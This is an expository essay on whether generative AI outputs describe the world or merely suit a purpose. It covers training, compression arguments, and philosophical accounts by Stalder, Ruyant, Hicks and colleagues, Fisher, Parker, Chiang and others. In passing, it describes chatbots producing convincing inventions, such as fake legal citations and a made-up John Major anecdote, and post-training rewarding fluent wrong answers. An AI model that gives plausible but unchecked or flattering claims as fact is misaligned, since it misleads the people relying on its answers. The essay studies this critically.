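# Do the Outputs of Generative Models Represent the World or Serve a Purpose?

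## What a generative model is and what the dispute is about

A generative model is a computer system that learns a probability distribution from examples and samples from it to produce new items of the same kind. The examples may be sentences, photographs, recordings, computer programs or protein structures. ChatGPT and Claude, which write text, run on generative models, as do image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) defines this formally: given any input x, such as a typed question, the model can draw an output Y from a distribution that depends on x. He adds that this procedure does not guarantee a correct output.

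Many outputs of generative models look like descriptions. A chatbot can produce the sentence "The bridge is open", and an image generator can produce what looks like a photograph of a street. On one view, such an output describes nothing and should be judged by whether it suits the purpose for which someone made it. On an opposing view, the model is a compressed form of its training data, so its outputs carry information about those data and, indirectly, about the world. Whether the two views conflict depends partly on how models produce their outputs.

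### From training data to output

A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs needs to learn only the boundary between the two groups, but one that produces new cat pictures must approximate how the pixels of cat pictures are distributed. Zoennchen points out that this takes more data, more training time and a larger model. The sorting program's label is right or wrong, while it is less obvious what a new cat picture could be wrong about. In its framework for classifying AI systems, the OECD (2022) calls the outputs of sorting models "predictions" and those of generative models "artefacts".

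Training a text model begins with an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. According to Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, developers clean the collection by removing duplicate paragraphs, dropping texts that contain blacklisted words, and filtering out passages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. The training text is therefore a selection from what people have written. Software then cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, uses about fifty thousand different tokens.

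In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. That is enough to define a distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a sequence is a product of such predictions:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A neural network computes the factors on the right. It contains up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to lower the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the collection (Tewari, 2025, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*). Each −log p term is zero when the model gave probability one to the token that came next, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training compares predictions only with the documents, not with the bridge or the planet that a document is about, and a false sentence in the collection counts as much as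 a true one. This stage produces a base model.

Many image generators instead use a method called diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it, usually with a caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Zylinska (2024) cautions in *Diffused Seeing* that diffusion is only one component of image generators and that some, such as Google's Parti, don't use it.

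A base model is awkward to use because, given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as documents often do. Developers therefore add post-training, which changes what the model produces using examples, human ratings or automatic checks. In the version that Ruyant describes, people rate outputs from an early copy of the model, and developers train a second network on those ratings until it can predict how a person would rate a new text. They then adjust the original model so that its texts get high predicted ratings. The score that post-training raises, here the predicted rating, is called the reward. In programming tasks, the reward can simply be whether the code passes its tests. Improvements in what AI systems can do increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's international report by AI scientists.

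Sampling starts from a prompt, the text that the user types. In a chatbot, the provider usually puts some text before the prompt to set up a conversation with a helpful AI assistant. The network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, partly at random. Software then appends that token to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how varied the choice is. If the procedure always picks the top token, the text often falls into repetitive loops, and if it can pick any token, the text soon becomes incoherent. Providers avoid both extremes, for instance by drawing only from the k most probable tokens.

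A claim about a generative model may concern its weights, the distribution the weights yield for a given prompt, or a single output drawn from that distribution, and it can be true of the weights but false of the output. Ruyant is inclined to treat the prompt and the decoding procedure as an interface around the model. On that view, the model itself only computes scores for the next token and never writes a sentence.

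### Representation and its target

A representation stands for something else, called its target, and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) ties representation to whether a person can examine the representation and form hypotheses about the target, as a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. The relation has a direction, so a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph. A representation does not have to copy or mirror its target.

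According to that entry, a model can also be inaccurate and still represent its target. The Thomson model of the atom, for example, is wrong but is still a model of the atom. Similarly, a chatbot's false reply may still describe something. The entry also covers models without any target, such as models of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Philosophers disagree about whether such models represent at all, and a generated photograph of a person who never existed raises much the same puzzle.

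Ruyant distinguishes misrepresentation from misuse. A bad map of Lisbon misrepresents Lisbon. A traveller who uses a good map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels is misusing it, and the resulting wrong turns don't show that the map is bad. Much of the dispute about generative models is over whether a false output is like a bad map of the world or like a decent map of something else that a reader has misused.

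To tell them apart, one needs to know what fixes the target, and philosophers have three main answers. Some appeal to similarity of content or structure between the representation and the thing, others to the user's intentions, and others to norms of appropriate use, which makers or an established practice may set. Intentions are the easiest condition to meet, but they do the least to make a representation informative about its target. In an example the encyclopedia entry discusses, a dinner guest may declare that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, but no one will learn anything about Madagascar by inspecting the salt shaker. Likewise, a user can decide to read a reply as being about the bridge, but that decision does not settle whether the reply is any guide to the bridge.

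### Whose purpose?

A purpose is what an output is for, which can mean at least three things. The training objective is to reduce prediction error in pre-training and to increase reward in post-training. The maker's aim is what the developer wants the product to be, such as an assistant that people will pay for. The user's aim is what the person using the model wants from it, which may be a fact, a joke or a paragraph for a novel.

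The developer's aim, the training reward and the user's aim can differ. A reward is an attempt to express the developer's aim as a number, and it can be inaccurate. For example, a hurried rater may score a fluent wrong answer above a halting right one. Users also bring aims that no developer foresaw. According to the OECD framework, developers can build a model for one set of objectives and people can then use it for another. The claim that an output "suits its purpose" is therefore incomplete until one says which of the three is meant.

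Something can serve a purpose and still be a representation. A metro map distorts distances because passengers care about the order of the stations and where to change trains, but it still represents the metro. The OECD framework states that people can develop many representations of one environment for different purposes, and that none of them is the uniquely correct one. Showing that something was made for a purpose is therefore not enough to show that it describes nothing.

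### What the word "model" leaves open

A model is ordinarily a model of something, but the OECD's definition of an AI model no longer requires it to represent anything. In 2022 the OECD described an AI model as a "computational representation" of all or part of an AI system's external environment. By 2024 it was using the term for "a core component of an AI system" that infers outputs from inputs, and it conceded that people interpret the word in different ways.

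*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift through a review that began with 896 academic papers and included more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. In older AI textbooks, it explains, a model was the part of an agent that held knowledge of how the world works and predicted what an action would lead to, while another part chose the action. Today's language models carry out tasks and make decisions themselves. According to the paper, they are still called models mainly because their design descends from research on modelling language. The OECD's change was only partial, since the 2024 memorandum also cites a standards definition of a model as a representation.

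Researchers who treat a language model as a model of something disagree about what it models. Sun and colleagues accept that GPT-3 after pre-training is a model of its corpus, but argue that after post-training it is at most an imprecise model of a perfect AI assistant. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. Ruyant proposes that they model a class of "appropriate" texts that their makers define. None of these targets is the external environment mentioned in the OECD's 2022 wording. Calling these systems models therefore doesn't settle whether their outputs represent the world, and the case has to rest on how the systems work and what people can learn from them.

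### Three claims and a bridge

The positions in the dispute reduce to three claims: that a model's output is about the world, that it is about the training data, and that someone made it to suit a purpose.

The claim that outputs represent the world is mainly about single outputs. "The bridge is open" has a target, the bridge, which it describes accurately or inaccurately. One way to support the claim is to show that training left some structure in the network's weights that corresponds to how things are. The worry is that many language models are trained only on text. Williams (2025) starts from this worry in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and asks whether such models can represent anything and, if so, what.

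The claim about the training data applies best to the distribution, because pre-training adjusts the distribution to match that data. It may also apply to the weights, if they store particular documents. It is weakest for a single output, since one random draw is compatible with many distributions. The claim about purpose concerns single outputs, particularly how a reader should judge them. Post-training extends this claim to the distribution by making replies that earn reward more likely. The claim implies much less about the weights, because a network could hold accurate information about bridges even if post-training had tuned its replies to please.

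More than one of these claims could be true at once, partly because they concern different objects. The training data are also largely about the world, so a distribution that matches reliable documents would be some guide to what those documents describe. And if raters check replies against the facts before scoring them, accuracy is part of what earns reward. The claims exclude each other only when someone adds a word like "only" or "nothing", as in "outputs describe nothing".

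Suppose a body of text contains many notices about a bridge, of which 70% say that it is open and 30% say that it is closed. Today the bridge is closed. A developer trains a model on the text, and when someone asks about the bridge, the model outputs "the bridge is open". What can we learn from this sentence?

The output is false as a statement about the bridge. It is legitimate but weak evidence about the notices, because it fits a collection in which most notices report an open bridge only slightly better than one with an even split. The 70% is a share of notices, which need not be the chance that the bridge is open on a given day, because the authority may post a notice every morning or only when something changes, and old notices stay in the text.

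If we judge the sentence by how well it serves a purpose, the verdict depends on whose purpose we consider. It works perfectly for a teacher who wanted a short example of an English sentence, and it is the kind of reply a developer wanted when rewarding brief, definite answers. It fails for a driver because the bridge is closed, so judging it by the driver's purpose also means judging whether it is accurate about the world.

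If the model's training text ends last month and the prompt contains no news, the sentence cannot carry any information about today's closure. If the user had pasted this morning's closure notice into the prompt, the same four words would be a different kind of error, because the model would have had the correct information.

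## The argument that outputs serve a purpose and do not describe the world

### Stalder's distinction between analytical and generative AI

In March 2025 Felix Stalder, who studies digital culture, argued that generated content does not represent an external world. He starts by distinguishing analytical AI, which recognises and classifies things, as spam filters have done since the late 1990s, from generative AI, which makes new things. Stalder sees no fundamental technical difference between them, since both find and evaluate patterns in data. They differ in their application, because people use analytical AI to make statements about data and generative AI to create something new from it.

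Stalder infers that analytical and generative AI call for different standards. Anyone can count the mistakes of a program that sorts cats from dogs, but someone who asks Midjourney, an image generator, for a picture of a cat looks at the result and likes it or doesn't. The fitting words for such a picture are "beautiful" and "ugly", or "good" and "bad". He concludes that only analytical AI can be correct to varying degrees.

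A photograph shows part of a scene that continues beyond the frame, so an investigator can ask what stood just to the left or look for a second picture from another angle. A generated picture has no such scene behind it, even if it looks like a photograph. Stalder therefore thinks it is meaningless to call even Gemini's 2024 pictures of female popes historically wrong.

Such pictures do not faithfully represent even the training data, because developers deliberately make some patterns more probable and others less so, for example to offset the under-representation of some groups. Stalder holds that choosing these corrections always involves values. Leaving them out would not make the result objective either, because archives reflect the perspectives of the people who made them. He concludes that generated content consists of variations on patterns in data, and that people should judge it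 by aesthetic and normative standards.

Stalder concedes that the boundary is fluid and that translation lies somewhere in between. Translation software can make obvious mistakes, which puts it closer to the analytical side, but when several translations of a passage are equally correct, choosing among them is again a matter of taste.

This concession weakens the argument considerably. Current translation software generates new text token by token, much as a chatbot does, so a generated output can still be wrong. We can call a translation wrong because it has a target, the source text, and summaries and transcripts have targets too.

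Stalder's conclusion also doesn't follow from his starting point. If analytical and generative AI differ only in application, then whether an output can be correct depends on what someone uses the system for. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph and asks whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The network produces the word "cat" by sampling from a distribution over tokens, and that word is right or wrong in the same way as a classifier's label. Stalder himself complains that developers steer Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, away from statements that are politically inconvenient but "statistically correct". Whatever he means by "statistically", his complaint assumes that a chatbot's statements can be correct about something.

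Something assembled from patterns can still represent something. A police artist can build a face out of stock eyes, noses and chins. Nobody has ever had exactly that face, but the drawing still represents a suspect and can be a poor likeness.

### Ruyant's change of target

Ruyant also denies that language models represent the world directly, but his argument is different. There are three main accounts of what determines a representation's target: content, users' intentions and norms of use. He applies each to language models.

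If similarity of content or structure determines what a model represents, a language model represents whatever its weights resemble. The obvious candidate is the structure of a language such as English. Manning and colleagues (2020) found some evidence of this resemblance in one family of language models. Some components attend to particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object, and the distances between the internal vectors for words match the distances between those words in linguists' syntax trees.

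But the weights contain much more than grammar. A language model can list the planets, add that astronomers removed Pluto from the list in 2006, and give a mnemonic for the rest, but little of this is part of what "planet" means. Post-training adds the developers' preferences about tone and conduct. Ruyant concludes that the weights as a whole resemble at best a mixture of rules, values, habits and facts, which is too ill-defined to serve as a target.

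On the second answer, the resemblance doesn't have to be real, as long as users suppose it is. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay with water flowing through it. Its users don't need to know fluid mechanics to say that water should move through the model as it does through the bay. No one can say in what respect the billions of weights in a language model should resemble the world.

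Users can still interpret the words in two ways. Given the input "Venus is a", a model may continue with "planet". A user can take this output to stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word that fits in that position. Chatbot users often seem to take it to stand for the astronomical object, and that reading would be legitimate if users' intentions determined what the output represents.

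Ruyant regards it as misuse, like navigating Brussels with a map of Lisbon. Intuitively, the map is still a map of Lisbon, even though the traveller intends it to guide her through Brussels. If her intention determined what the map represented, it would now be a very inaccurate map of Brussels. Judging it to be a map of Lisbon therefore requires a standard that does not depend on what the user has in mind, and Ruyant finds that standard in norms of use.

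He argues that, by those norms, a language model represents the class of texts that are appropriate given its makers' aims. Developers begin to define this class when they filter the training text, and post-training narrows it much further. In use, the model mostly produces imaginary members of the class, which makes a chat a kind of fiction. Ruyant expects the same analysis to hold for DALL-E, as a model of images, and for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as a model of Go games.

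Unlike Stalder, he holds that outputs represent something, but that they represent texts rather than the world. An output can still misrepresent those texts. For instance, a chatbot that insults a customer is a bad guide to the texts its maker considers appropriate.

The new target also depends on the world, because Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define the class of appropriate texts. If a developer wants an assistant that gives drivers correct information, a reply that a closed bridge is open is inappropriate because the bridge is closed. This is hard to reconcile with his further claim that a language model's tendency to make things up is not a defect.

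### Three reasons for choosing texts over the world

Ruyant has three reasons for thinking that the norms point to texts, and he admits that they are debatable.

One argument is about tokens. Some language models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". These fragments can represent parts of a word but not parts of anything in the world, so he concludes that tokens in general stand for words and pieces of words. That may be right about tokens, but it doesn't follow that sentences made of them don't represent the world. A printed sentence about Venus is about the planet, even though the letter V doesn't stand for any part of it.

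The argument from training data is stronger. We take a model trained on molecular data to represent molecules, so by the same reasoning a model trained on texts represents something linguistic. Its proponent adds that makers who wanted a model of the world would have used data from the world.

But texts are among people's main records of the world. A historian of ancient Rome works largely from texts, and her book is about Rome, not manuscripts. Molecular data are also records, produced by instruments and people, so they differ from texts in how directly they record the world. Ruyant grants that we can draw inferences about the world through inferences about language.

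His reason is weaker still for image generators, since a photograph is a fairly direct record of a scene. It also applies poorly to post-training with automatic checks, where the reward may depend on whether a program runs correctly. The argument does show that a model trained on text is connected to the world indirectly, and that whatever the texts omit or get wrong can affect its outputs.

The last reason is that the makers call these systems models of language, not models of the world. This is weak evidence, because the name partly reflects the research tradition the systems came from. Makers also call them assistants and promote them as sources of answers. Ruyant concedes that vendors may encourage what he regards as misuse. But on his own account, makers and established practice help determine what a representation is about. If the makers offer a chatbot for answering factual questions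 and many people use it that way, it is unclear why the norm should still be that its outputs are only about language.

He answers that many people use language models mainly to process text, and converse with them only in play or as a means to an end. This is an empirical claim, so evidence about how people use the models could count against it.

The comparison with the map is also imperfect. Travellers using a map of Lisbon in Brussels would keep getting lost and soon give up on it, whereas chatbots often answer factual questions correctly. Ruyant accepts that norms of representation are sensitive to how adequate a representation is. Asking chatbots for facts could therefore become a legitimate practice, at least for the kinds of question they answer reliably.

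### Text produced without concern for truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who pay no attention to whether what they say is true, from liars, who say what they believe to be false in order to deceive. A student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading is bullshitting in this sense.

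Hicks and his co-authors distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing, human-like text, which is not the same as conveying truths.

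The argument's proponents acknowledge that its first half would apply equally to a rock. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks as if it could be true or false.

They also object to the word "hallucination", the usual term for an error that a model produces itself rather than copying from its data or prompt. In people, a hallucination is a failure of perception, but ChatGPT perceives nothing, and its false sentences come from the same process as its true ones. A lawyer who prepared a brief with ChatGPT discovered that most of the cases cited in it did not exist. On this account, ChatGPT was working normally when it produced them.

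The argument concerns how the text is produced and leaves open whether it is true. A bullshitter can be right by luck, and Hicks and his co-authors apply the term to ChatGPT's correct answers too. They accept that its answers may be right more often than chance, because people's writing is. Their view conflicts with Stalder's, because indifference to whether a sentence is true only makes sense if the sentence can be true or false.

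Fisher (2024) partly accepts the charge that language models bullshit, but she doubts that a machine without a mind can be indifferent to anything or count as a speaker at all. Stones on a beach that form the word "hi" by chance are not greeting anyone. She therefore looks for a feature of the system that could stand in for the speaker's attitude. In her adapted definition, a language model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a claim whose truth it has not assessed.

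Unconstrained next-token prediction meets this definition, but a system does not if it checks its draft against outside sources or passes the question to a database or a calculating program. So the same network might produce bullshit in one product but not in another.

Fisher gives an example of what a check might change. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such event. The reply set the accident in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. Other users could still get invented stories from similar prompts, so the change does not show that OpenAI had added a check.

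Her standard is deliberately low. The sources can be poor and the answer false, as long as there was some attempt to verify it, because a misinformed person isn't a bullshitter either. Passing her test therefore doesn't guarantee reliability, but the test shows that indifference to truth depends on the whole system and not only on next-token prediction.

Hicks and his co-authors were sceptical of such remedies. They pointed out that a chatbot can send a database the wrong query or misread the answer, and that connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha brought only moderate gains. That evidence came from 2023, and AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. Their deeper objection was that a database only makes the text more convincing, because the system still isn't trying to convey information. Even if it isn't trying to do so, its calculation can still help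 a user who wants the right distance between two cities.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that Fisher and other critics answer the Glasgow argument only partially or not on its own terms. His *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive for disregarding the truth. Someone rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but they aren't bullshitting because they have no such motive, and neither does a chatbot. This is a reasonable objection to the word "bullshit", but Hicks and his co-authors could drop the word and still maintain that the system is not designed to convey truths.

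Routledge also challenges that claim by comparing a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a language model can track truth indirectly by following patterns in text. For example, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

The analogy also suggests where a language model will fail. A compass is a good guide to geographic north where magnetic north lies in nearly the same direction, and a bad one near the poles, where it may not. Probable text and true text coincide for well-known facts about Shakespeare, but they differ when many writers repeat the same mistake or when the relevant fact is too recent for anyone to have written about it. A model's indifference to truth may also vary, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests whether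 post-training on human feedback increases it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides a counterexample to the claim that generative AI cannot be correct. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. Every step of a Lean proof is explicit enough for a computer program to check that it follows from the axioms and earlier results, and the outcome of that check doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the proof beautiful.

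Checking a proof gives people a much better reason to believe it, but does not make it correct. If the proof was correct when its Lean version was checked, it was already correct before that version existed. This answers a defender of Stalder who might credit the checker, which is an analytical program, and say that the generative model merely supplied a candidate.

A better defence is that mathematics is not part of the external world, so a proof can be correct without describing anything in it. Philosophers disagree over what mathematics is about. A correct generated proof refutes the claim that generated content cannot be correct, but leaves open whether such content can represent an external world.

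Ordinary examples show that outputs can be right or wrong about the world. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it outputs "The capital of France is Paris", which is one of Fisher's examples, the answer is correct. Pictures can be right or wrong too. A user who requests the flag of Norway may get the wrong colours, and a diagram of the human heart for a biology lesson is wrong if it has only three chambers, however attractive it is.

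Still, a weaker version of Stalder's claim holds, because many requests are not about a particular thing. Someone who asks for a picture of a quiet street at dusk usually has no specific street in mind, so the result can't be inaccurate about one, and it makes sense to judge it by taste or usefulness. Fisher similarly holds that text outputs can be true or false when they answer a fact-seeking prompt, but not when the user has asked for fiction. We therefore can't tell from an output's form alone whether it describes anything, since a sentence that reads as a statement of fact may belong to a story, and a picture that looks like a photograph may show no actual place.

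Part of the Glasgow argument also still holds. Pre-training does not compare an output with its target, even when it has one, so it does not guarantee that the output is accurate. An accurate output usually has some explanation, such as reliable training documents, correct information in the prompt, or a check that filtered out errors. A reader with no reason to think such an explanation applies has little reason to rely on the output, even if it is true.

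### Accuracy as a purpose

Stalder and the Glasgow philosophers both contrast serving a purpose with describing the world. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker develops an account on which the two need not compete. She argues that we should assess models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, which differs from asking how accurately and completely they represent their targets. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. An extremely accurate flood simulation that takes a month to run, for example, is no use for tomorrow's forecast.

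On this view, accurate description can be the purpose or something the purpose requires. If engineers want to predict the height of a flood to within half a metre, an adequate model must be that accurate about the height, but they may not need it to get the colour of the water right.

Parker writes about scientific models, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's reply. A lorry driver who asks about a bridge may need to know its weight limit, so "the bridge is open" can be true and still inadequate for her. A cyclist comparing two routes may be satisfied with travel times that are off by several minutes. These users need different amounts of detail and precision, but neither can judge a reply without considering what it is about.

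Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider invented facts fairly minor if a chatbot's only point is to mimic human conversation, but serious if companies want it to replace search engines or assist doctors. In the second case, the user wants accurate information, and a convincing falsehood doesn't provide it. Text can therefore be convincing, as its developer intended, and still be inadequate for the reader because it describes the world inaccurately.

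Parker also distinguishes a model that serves a purpose on one occasion from a model that is very likely to serve it on occasions of a given kind. The distinction matters for generative models because their outputs are partly random. A chatbot that outputs "the bridge is open" because most notices in its training text contained that statement will give a driver the right answer on a day when the bridge is open. Before relying on it regularly, she would need to know what it outputs on days when the bridge is closed.

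## The counterview that a model is a compressed form of its training data

### A blurry copy of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compared the chatbot to a compressed copy of all the text on the web. Compression stores a file in fewer bits. Lossless compression lets a computer restore the original exactly, while lossy compression discards part of the original, so the computer can restore only an approximation. JPEG, a common format for photographs, is lossy, and a heavily compressed JPEG looks blurry.

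Chiang's main example is a photocopier. In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. David Kriesel, the computer scientist who investigated the fault, explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that such machines cut a scanned page into small patches, store one patch from each group that looks alike, and reuse it for the others. The lossless version of this method also saves the differences between each original patch and its replacement, but Xerox's software seems to have skipped that step. The wrong numbers were legible. According to Kriesel, people noticed them only because a copy gave a room a smaller area than the one next to it, though the room was much larger.

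Chiang asks us to imagine storing the whole web on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. The server would have to keep statistical regularities instead of exact words, so it could answer questions only with the gist. On this view, ChatGPT's invented answers are compression errors, plausible text that fills in for what was discarded. "ChatGPT is bullshit" later stressed that a chatbot's true and false sentences come out of the same process. But the photocopier's right and wrong numbers also came out of the same process, and its output was still a copy of a floor plan.

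Chiang invented the one per cent figure, but real models are also much smaller than their training data. Princeton AI Lab's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* puts the data at tens of terabytes and the model on the order of gigabytes.

Chiang doubted that such a copy involves any understanding. He pointed out that the best way to compress a million worked sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3 hadn't done so, since it got only about ten per cent of five-digit sums right. Models now prove research-level theorems, so that evidence is out of date, but his point about how best to compress the sums still matters.

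He also proposed a test of his analogy, saying it would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models. Developers now do train models on other models' outputs. But they often select those outputs first, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests, and this selection adds information that the first model's weights did not supply. Either way, his test measures how much useful information the compression loses, not whether the weights are a compressed form of the data.

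### What the copy is a copy of

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) that JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, while ChatGPT does not need to recreate any particular article. An existing encyclopedia article is a random example of the many good ones that could be written on its topic. Fortnow compares training, which removes this randomness, to removing water from orange juice to make concentrate. Sampling then adds the randomness back.

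He expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a string x. One can split the description of x into a program p that describes a set of similar strings and a number that says which member of the set x is. If the set has m members and p is well chosen, then

|p| + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

A list of 1,000 bridge notices, in no particular order, might have 700 that say "open" and 300 that say "closed". About 10 bits can state the number 700, which describes the set of all lists with that mix. Picking out the actual list takes about 876 more bits. On Fortnow's view, an ideal generative model would keep the 10 bits, discard the 876, and substitute new random bits each time someone samples from it.

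In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho defends the comparison between language models and JPEG. He argues that both methods turn one distribution into a simpler one. JPEG simplifies the distribution of natural images, because many different originals end up as the same compressed picture. In language modelling, Cho takes the original distribution to be the training examples themselves. Compression can lose something that was probable in the original or make something probable that was not there. People call the second change hallucination, but Cho points out that it also lets a model generalise to new sentences.

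So Fortnow and Cho disagree about what original the training compresses. A newly generated article is a faithful sample of Fortnow's original but departs from Cho's. Cho's definition has the advantage that the original exists and anyone with access can inspect it. But under that definition, a true sentence that no document contains departs from the original in the same way as an invented accident, and we can distinguish them only by using a target outside the training text. Fortnow's set avoids this problem by including only articles that explain their topic well. That is a standard of quality, much like Ruyant's class of appropriate texts, and a collection of documents doesn't supply it by itself.

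### Why predicting well means compressing well

The link between models and compression is mathematical. The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p. An item with probability one half takes one bit, one with probability one quarter takes two, and a certain one takes none.

Suppose a model gives the next bridge notice a probability of 0.7 of saying "open" and 0.3 of saying "closed", whatever the earlier notices said. "Open" then costs 0.51 bits and "closed" costs 1.74. Since 70% of the notices say "open", the average is

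0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 0.88 bits

A code that spends one bit on every notice needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 notices, and this one needs about 881.

Nobody can send 0.51 of a bit, so arithmetic coding turns the whole list into a single number. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, so "open" gets the part from 0 to 0.7 and "closed" gets the rest. It divides each new range in the same proportion. For the list "open, closed, open", the first notice narrows the range to 0–0.7, the second to 0.49–0.7 and the third to 0.49–0.637. The final range is 0.147 wide, which is the probability of the whole list (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7).

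The encoder then sends enough binary digits to identify a number inside the range. Here the three digits 100 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.5 and 0.625. The theoretical length was 2.77 bits. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the list. According to the formula in *Information Capacity* (2025), the code is less than two bits longer than the theoretical length, however long the list is, apart from tiny rounding errors.

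Wrong probabilities make the code longer. If the model gave "open" a probability of 0.9, the average code length would rise to 1.10 bits, more than with no model. The code is shortest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the list. Pre-training lowers the same average of −log p, so it also trains the model to compress. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that engineers can therefore calculate a model's compression rate from its training loss without building the encoder.

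### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. They used its probabilities in an arithmetic coder to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

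| Data | gzip, a general-purpose program | Specialised format | Chinchilla 70B | Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 32.3% | – | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |
| Image patches | 70.7% | 58.5% (PNG) | 48.0% | 14,048.0% |
| Speech | 36.4% | 30.9% (FLAC) | 21.0% | 14,021.0% |
| Random data | 100.0% | – | 100.8% | 14,100.8% |

The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%. By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images and sound more than formats designed for them. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up an image's patterns from the earlier part of each 2,048-byte piece. A much smaller network trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the image data.

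The last column counts the weights as part of the compressed file. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of data being compressed. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model of this size could save space overall only when compressing terabytes of data. The sender could instead transmit the training program and let the receiver train an identical network as the data arrive. This avoids sending the weights, but both sides have to carry out the training, which requires far too much computation for a model like Chinchilla.

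These results show that the model predicts well, but they don't show that its weights contain the data. To restore a text exactly, the receiver needs both the weights and the code bits, which record where the text differs from the model's predictions. The missing step in Xerox's software would similarly have recorded where each patch differed from its replacement. Someone chatting with a model has no code bits for any document, so Chiang's claim about lossy copies needs separate support.

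Conversely, any compressor can be used as a generative model by treating a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the compressed file. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete half-finished images, the results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. They add that good compression does not strictly guarantee good samples, since small errors accumulate as a model continues its own output.

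Smaller models have since compressed text well too. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, combined a language model of 135 million weights with several simpler predictors and compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.74% of its size, about a third the size of gzip's output. At two bytes per weight, however, even this model would be larger than the uncompressed text.

### Training as lossy compression

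*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues for Chiang's view more directly. It claims that pre-training is lossy compression, in which a network learns to keep what helps it predict the text that follows and to discard the rest.

Their measure compares how much information the network's internal activity carries about the preceding text with how much it carries about the text to come. Compression is optimal when every bit kept about the preceding text is also a bit about the text to come. They followed the OLMo2 family of models through training, using copies its developers had published from different stages. In the version with 7 billion weights, the network's activity first gained information about the coming text and then shed information about the preceding text, approaching the optimum. The version with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but then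 drifted away from the optimum. Across 47 models, those closer to the optimum tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

This is good evidence that trained networks selectively discard a great deal of information. But the measurements are of the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, and most cover single tokens or short runs of tokens. They don't show how much of the training data the weights contain, so the summary that language models learn "an optimal compression of the Internet" goes further than the data support.

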